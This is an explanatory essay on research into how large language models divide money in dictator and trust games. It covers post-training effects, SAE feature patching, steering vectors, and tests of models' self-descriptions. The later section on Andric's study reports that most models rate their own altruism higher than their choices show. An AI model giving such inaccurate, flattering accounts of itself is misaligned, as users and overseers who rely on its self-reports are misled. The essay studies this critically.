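Binz and colleagues used a much broader set of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. Post-training made models worse at predicting people in nearly every direct comparison. The effect was small, at about 0.11 standard deviations for ordinary chat models, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Among the types of experiment, it was smallest in economic games, at 0.06, according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*.

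The score depends on the probability that a model gave to what each person actually did, so it penalizes overconfident predictions. If a person in a dictator game keeps everything, a model that gave this a probability of 36% gets a penalty of 1.0 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.36), while one that gave it 1% gets 4.6. A chat model that put nearly all its probability on people giving half would score very badly, even though half is a common choice.

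Overconfidence is only part of the explanation, because Binz and colleagues found that models' top answers matched people's less often after post-training. Making models surer of the answers they already favored would not have changed their top answers. Other kinds of post-training can improve the match. Centaur, a model further trained to fit human responses, predicted people better than it had before that training, even on tasks it hadn't seen. What the training rewards or imitates seems to matter more than whether a model has been post-trained at all.

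### From a human-like spread to half nearly every time

Reinforcement learning on human ratings usually has two aims that pull against each other. It raises the model's reward, and it penalizes the model for moving away from the probabilities it started with. If the training finds the best possible balance, the result is

new probability of *x* ∝ old probability of *x* × exp(*r*(*x*)/β)

Here *x* is an answer, *r*(*x*) is its reward, and ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. β sets the strength of the penalty, and the smaller it is, the more a given difference in reward matters. This β is unrelated to the one in Fehr and Schmidt's function.

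No one has measured the base model's gifts, so let the human shares stand in for them. In Engel's data, about 36% of dictators give nothing and 17% give half. Suppose these are the only two options. The odds of half against zero are then 17/36, or 0.47. For the model to give half 95% of the time, the odds have to rise to 95/5, or 19. The reward therefore has to multiply them by about 40, and

*r*(half) − *r*(zero) = β × ln 40 ≈ 3.7β

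That may not take much. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the difference in reward is 0.37. In the usual model of human ratings, this means that raters choose the answer with the equal split over the selfish one about 59% of the time, since 1/(1 + exp(−0.37)) is 0.59. A mild preference among raters could turn a mostly selfish model into one that nearly always gives half. (This is an upper limit on the effect, since real training usually stops well before the best balance. The starting point is also normally the model after SFT, which may already have moved toward half by imitating polite examples.)

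The formula also helps assess a popular explanation of equal splits, which is that post-training makes models' answers less varied. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies showing that it does. If this only means that a model gives its most likely answers more often, it works like lowering the temperature. A human-like model would then give zero more often, because zero is its most likely answer.

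| Change to the human shares | Gives nothing | Gives half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 32% |
| Narrowing, as at temperature 0.5 | 82% | 18% |
| Narrowing, as at temperature 0.25 | 95% | 5% |
| Reward advantage of β for half | 44% | 56% |
| Reward advantage of 2β for half | 22% | 78% |
| Reward advantage of 3.7β for half | 5% | 95% |

So narrowing alone would turn a model that gave like Engel's dictators into one that kept everything. The model would end up giving half only if training favored giving half over giving nothing, whether through rewards or through the examples in SFT.

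But the base model may never have resembled those dictators. In the £1 experiment of Brañas-Garza and colleagues, more than 60% of the players gave half and about 10% gave nothing. If a base model started with those shares, narrowing its distribution as sampling at temperature 0.5 does would raise equal splits to about 97% of the responses that gave either half or nothing, even if training didn't reward fairness. A base model could easily start out that way, because most of the sharing in its training text happens outside economics laboratories. For example, two friends in a story who find $10 probably split it.

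## Internal features and self-descriptions as tests of a disposition

Comparing a base model with its chat version would show when in training a generous tendency appeared, but not whether the tendency is more than a habit of writing "50" after a certain kind of question. To find out, researchers have begun to examine what happens inside a model as it decides, and to compare models' choices with their descriptions of themselves.

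Suppose a chat model gives half in every dictator game that anyone tries. We could reasonably call this a trained disposition if three more things were true. First, a feature inside the model causes it to give, even when nobody has told it to be generous. Second, the same feature affects what the model does in other situations where it can help someone by giving something up, but doesn't affect unrelated answers. Third, the model's description of its own generosity matches its choices. The third condition is the least essential, because people can also be generous without knowing it.

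### Finding features that differ between generous and selfish prompts

The most detailed internal evidence comes from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, in which Zhang and colleagues studied Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it to divide $100 with another player and calculated its average gift from the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens.

The model gave 46.4% when the system prompt described it as "a decision maker", 49.1% as "a generous decision maker", and 22.1% as "a selfish decision maker". The generous description raised giving by less than 3 points, while the selfish one lowered it by about 24.

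To find out what the extra word changes inside the model, the researchers looked at its residual stream, a list of 4,096 numbers that each of the model's 32 layers updates for every token. A single number in this list can play a part in several unrelated concepts, so the list is hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the list as a sum of patterns, called features:

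*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Here *h* is the list, each *d* is a fixed pattern of 4,096 numbers, each *f* is how active that pattern is, and *b* is a constant. "Sparse" means that nearly every *f* is zero for any one token. The autoencoder in this study has 64 times as many features as the list has numbers, or 262,144 per layer and about 8.4 million in all.

The researchers subtracted the model's state under the selfish prompt from its state under the generous one, and measured how far the difference pointed along each feature. They repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts, which changed the stake or used words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They discarded features that were inactive in any pair or changed direction between pairs. Of the rest, they kept the 2,048 with the largest average contribution, or 0.024% of all the features.

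The words a feature makes more likely give a rough idea of what it does. One feature in layer 23 promotes "split" and "50", and one in layer 28 promotes "zero" and "0".

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the features by the kind of question that activates them. They used 90 questions that need several steps, such as grade-school arithmetic and logic puzzles, and 90 that mostly need quick association, such as whether a film review is positive. If a feature is active on *d* of the deliberate questions and *q* of the quick ones, its score is

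(*d* − *q*)/(*d* + *q*)

Of the 983 features that were active often enough to score, the researchers labeled the top third deliberate and the bottom third quick.

### Swapping features between two runs

A feature can differ between the two prompts without affecting the gift. Activation patching tests whether it does:

1. Run the game with the selfish prompt and record how active the chosen features are.
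2. Run it again with the generous prompt, but overwrite those features with the recorded values.
3. Leave the rest of the input and the model alone, and see how much the gift changes.

The last column of the table compares each change with the 27-point gap between the generous and selfish prompts.

| Features copied from the selfish run | Average gift | Change in points | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
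| None | 49.1% | – | – |
| All 2,048 | 30.5% | −18.6 | 69% |
| Deliberate and quick together (655) | 30.3% | −18.8 | 70% |
| Deliberate only (328) | 38.8% | −10.3 | 38% |
| Quick only (327) | 48.1% | −1.0 | 4% |
| Random unlabeled features (327) | 48.6% | −0.5 | 2% |

Copying features from the generous run into the selfish one gave similar results in the opposite direction. This is good evidence that a small set of features causes most of the persona word's effect.

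The researchers conclude that the deliberate features influence the answer more directly than the quick ones. Replacing only the quick features changes the gift by 1.0 point, but they matter more than that. When the deliberate features have already been replaced, replacing the quick ones lowers the gift by another 8.5 points (18.8 − 10.3). Perhaps either group can partly make up for a change in the other, in which case testing them separately understates the influence of both.

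The label "deliberate" is also too strong. The model had to answer immediately with a number, so it could not reason in writing. Arithmetic questions helped define the label, so some of these features may simply process numbers, which would matter when the answer is a number. They are also more common in the later layers, closer to the output. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Li and Shirado's finding that reasoning models usually give less. The deliberate features lower the gift when they come from a selfish run and raise it when they come from a generous one, so they don't inherently make the model fairer.

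### Steering other games

Patching swaps one recorded state for another. Steering adds an adjustable amount of a fixed direction instead:

new state = *h* + α*v*

The direction *v* is the difference between the generous and selfish feature activations, and α sets the strength and sign of the push along it. Under the neutral prompt, a positive α made the model more likely to split equally, and a negative α moved its gifts toward zero.

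Zhang and colleagues then used the same direction in games they had not used to find it. In the trust game, where investments are tripled, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with α = 1, and 2.8% with α = −1. Steering had generally consistent effects in the ultimatum game, a shared-pot game, and dictator games that multiplied each dollar given by 4 or by 0.25.

As a check, the researchers steered the model while it answered three short reasoning puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together, the bat costs $10 more than the ball, and the model has to find the price of the ball. The answers hardly changed, so steering doesn't simply push every number up or down.

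That check is fairly weak, though, because when a model is sure of the right answer, that answer may be hard to change. The puzzles also don't involve dividing money, whereas in most of the games the model chooses an amount *x* to hand over and is told that it keeps the rest. A direction that meant only "keep less" could have changed the model's choices in all of those games without having anything to do with the other player.

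Two other tasks are relevant to this possibility because neither involves another person. In one, the model could invest part of $100 for a year at 10% interest. In the other, it could put money into an asset that would either double in value or become worthless. The researchers relate the results to evidence that people's preferences about money, risk and time tend to go together, which suggests that steering affected these tasks too. A direction for keeping less money would also affect them. Having the model divide $100 between two strangers would be a useful further test, since its own generosity should then make no difference.

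The unsteered model's choices are a more serious problem for the idea of a general disposition. It gives 46% in the dictator game but invests only 16% in the trust game. If the model expects nothing back, the trust game is a dictator game that triples every gift. A dictator who normally gives half should then send at least 25%, by the logic of the multiplier test.

Expecting some money back wouldn't explain the low investment either. If the other player returns a share *r* of the tripled money, and *r* is at most one half, the payoffs are equal when the investor sends

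*s* = 1/(4 − 6*r*)

This is 25% when *r* is zero and rises to 50% when *r* is one third. The actual 16% is lower than any of these figures.

The most likely explanation is that the model treats the trust game as a financial risk. In the prompt, the other player "may" return part of the money sent, and sending it is profitable only if more than a third comes back. A model that applies one rule to sharing and another to investing could easily choose 46% in one game and 16% in the other. Such a model would tend to share in dictator games without being generally willing to give up money for others.

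### A disposition or a role?

Zhang and colleagues found their features by telling the model to be generous or selfish, so those features may encode which character the prompt asks for. The eight other pairs of prompts don't rule this out, because each also names a character.

Other teams have found such directions in much the same way. *Persona Vectors in Games* gave Qwen2.5-7B 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charity and helping coworkers, with instructions to answer either altruistically or selfishly. It used the average difference between the model's internal states under the two instructions as an altruism vector. In the dictator game, the model gave $15 out of $100 without steering and up to $55 when steered with this vector. This transfer is impressive because the dilemmas weren't economic games.

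Steering the other way lowered gifts slightly at first, but stronger steering raised them again. This may be because a model giving $15 has little left to cut, or because selfishness is not the exact opposite of altruism inside the model.

Cook and colleagues built a similar vector from their currency-trading version of the game by describing the model as either "a rationally optimizing agent" or "a fair and equitable agent". Steering with this vector moved offers in the plain dictator game toward zero or toward half. Even Gemma 3, which otherwise offered nothing, made more equal offers under extreme steering.

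These experiments show that models have internal directions that can change how much they give, but not that the same directions determine what a model gives when nobody steers it or assigns it a character. Similarly, if a person can put on a foreign accent, changing whatever produces that accent would alter their speech but wouldn't explain how they normally talk.

The distinction may be less sharp for a chat model, whose default could itself be a role. If post-training teaches a model to act as a considerate assistant, the features for "generous decision maker" might be partly active all the time, and its internal state under a neutral prompt should resemble its state under a generous one. But Qwen's state without any instruction was about as far from its generous state as its state under selfish instructions was, which fits its small gifts. Llama gives nearly as much under the neutral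 prompt as under the generous one, so if these features explain its default, its neutral state should be closer to its generous state.

Researchers could test this more directly by switching off the features under the neutral prompt and checking whether the model gives less. They could also look for features without assigning the model a character, by comparing neutral wordings under which it gives half with neutral wordings under which it gives little. If they found the same features, the role-playing explanation would be much less convincing.

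Steering may not be much more powerful than a good prompt. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Steering generally outperformed simple persona prompts across four tasks, but its advantage narrowed against prompts that included examples or asked for reasoning steps. The paper's altruism test is weak evidence about giving, however, because the model played the responder in an ultimatum game. A selfish responder would also accept a low offer, since accepting earns more than rejecting.

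Even if the features explained the neutral gifts, they could have come from the original training text instead of post-training. Zhang and colleagues leave this question open. Repeating the search in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B would help answer it.

### An attempt to steer the effect of gender

In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) used the same Llama model and tried to change how a persona's gender affects giving. Each player started with $20, and the dictator had another $20 to divide. The prompts varied the dictator's gender and age, whether the two players would meet later, and whether the dictator could also take money.

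In 1,000 runs without steering, the model calculated the final amounts correctly 571 times. It gave nothing in 35% of those runs and half in the other 65%, for an average of about 32%, which is 14 percentage points less than it gave in Zhang and colleagues' neutral game. So this model's giving isn't very stable across prompts, even without steering.

Ma calculated a gender vector by subtracting the average internal state for male personas from the average for female ones, then removed whatever it shared with the vectors for the other variables. A second vector, the decision vector, was the difference between runs in which the model gave $10 and runs in which it gave nothing. Ma kept only the part of the gender vector that lay along the decision vector and added it to one layer at a time. Testing 31 layers at 61 strengths each made 1,891 versions of the experiment, with 1,000 runs per version.

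Gender had a significant effect in 320 versions (17%). In 315 of these, female personas were more likely than male ones to give, even in versions that steered away from "female". The strength of the steering was almost uncorrelated with the size of the effect. Ma still argues that the method can substantially change how a persona's traits affect decisions, and suggests that complex interactions inside the model explain the lack of a pattern.

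A simpler explanation is that steering didn't change the effect of gender. In the unsteered runs, the regression coefficient for female personas was 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.58. If the true coefficient were 0.18 in every version, chance variation alone would produce significant positive results in about 320 of the 1,891 versions and significant negative results in about three. Ma found 315 significant positive results and five significant negative ones.

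The design makes this outcome likely, because each version applied the same shift along the decision vector to male and female personas. That might change how much both give, but there is no obvious reason it should change the difference between them.

In Ma's measurements, the gender vector pointed in a fairly similar direction to the decision vector but contributed very little to the decision. A concept can therefore line up with generosity inside a model and still hardly affect how much the model gives.

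### Whether models describe themselves accurately

In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) compared 24 models' self-descriptions with their choices. The models came from nine developers and included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

For the self-description, each model rated 15 statements from 1 to 7. One statement was that the model usually encourages users to do small favors that greatly help someone else. For the behavioral test, each model answered 17 either/or questions three times, and its score was the share of answers that favored other people.

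| | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description, rescaled to 0–100% | 77.5% | 45.2% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 92.2% (Mistral Large) |
| Choices that favored others | 65.6% | 47.9% (Mistral Nemo) | 85.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

Models that described themselves as more altruistic tended to choose somewhat more altruistically, but the correlation was only 0.36 and not statistically significant (p = 0.08). With 24 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.66. Eighteen models (75%) scored more than 5 points higher on self-description than on behavior, which Andric calls overconfidence. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, scoring 89% on self-description and 56% on behavior.

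(A third test had the models sort words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "other-interest" and "self-interest". They did this very well, but that mostly shows that they know what the words mean.)

The claim that most models overstate their altruism depends on comparing two percentages that aren't on the same scale. A rating of 5.65 out of 7 becomes 77.5%, but that doesn't imply that a model should choose the altruistic option 77.5% of the time. The behavioral score also depends on which questions are in the test. One kind of question asks whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and waiting may be sound safety advice. If every model had refused the altruistic option in two such questions, excluding them would raise the average score from 65.6% to 74.3% and remove most of the gap between the two percentages.

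The correlation doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on how the models compare with one another. It is therefore the better evidence, and it suggests that a model's self-description is at most a rough guide to its choices.

Neither test is very close to a dictator game. Only four of the 17 questions are in the category that includes splitting $10 anonymously, in which the options are to keep everything or split equally. The other categories include giving up a free Saturday and sharing an idea with someone competing for the same promotion. A model that always chose the equal split in those four questions could score anywhere from 24% to 100% overall.

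The model also advises a friend instead of deciding for itself, and this change greatly altered some models' answers in Cook and colleagues' experiment. Many of the self-description statements are about advice to users too, so they don't cover what the model would do with its own money.

The either/or format also removes the most relevant answer. In a pilot study with three options, every model chose the balanced one every time. Andric regarded this as hedging and dropped the middle option so that the models' answers would differ. But many chat models also strongly prefer the middle in dictator games, so the pilot may be better evidence about their giving than the main test.

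Llama 3.1 8B, whose internals both Ma and Zhang et al. examined, was the only model to score clearly lower on self-description (45.2%) than on behavior (62.5%). The low self-description score could be modesty, but random ratings would average 50%, so it could also mean that the model didn't answer the questionnaire meaningfully.

Judging steering by what a model writes can also overstate its effect on what the model chooses. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, GPT-4.1-mini rated how altruistic Qwen's answers were, and the researchers recorded the amounts separately. In a game where the model could compensate a player it had harmed, strong steering tripled the altruism rating but raised the payment by only half. Steering toward forgiveness made the model write more forgivingly to a player who had betrayed its trust, but send that player less money.

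In a fairer test of self-description, researchers would ask a model in one call how much it would give in a particular dictator game, and have it play that same game in another. They could repeat this across many wordings and multipliers, so that a model couldn't do well just by answering "half" every time. They could also ask for the prediction while steering the model. If steering changed the gift but not the prediction, the model's self-description wouldn't depend on whatever controls its giving.
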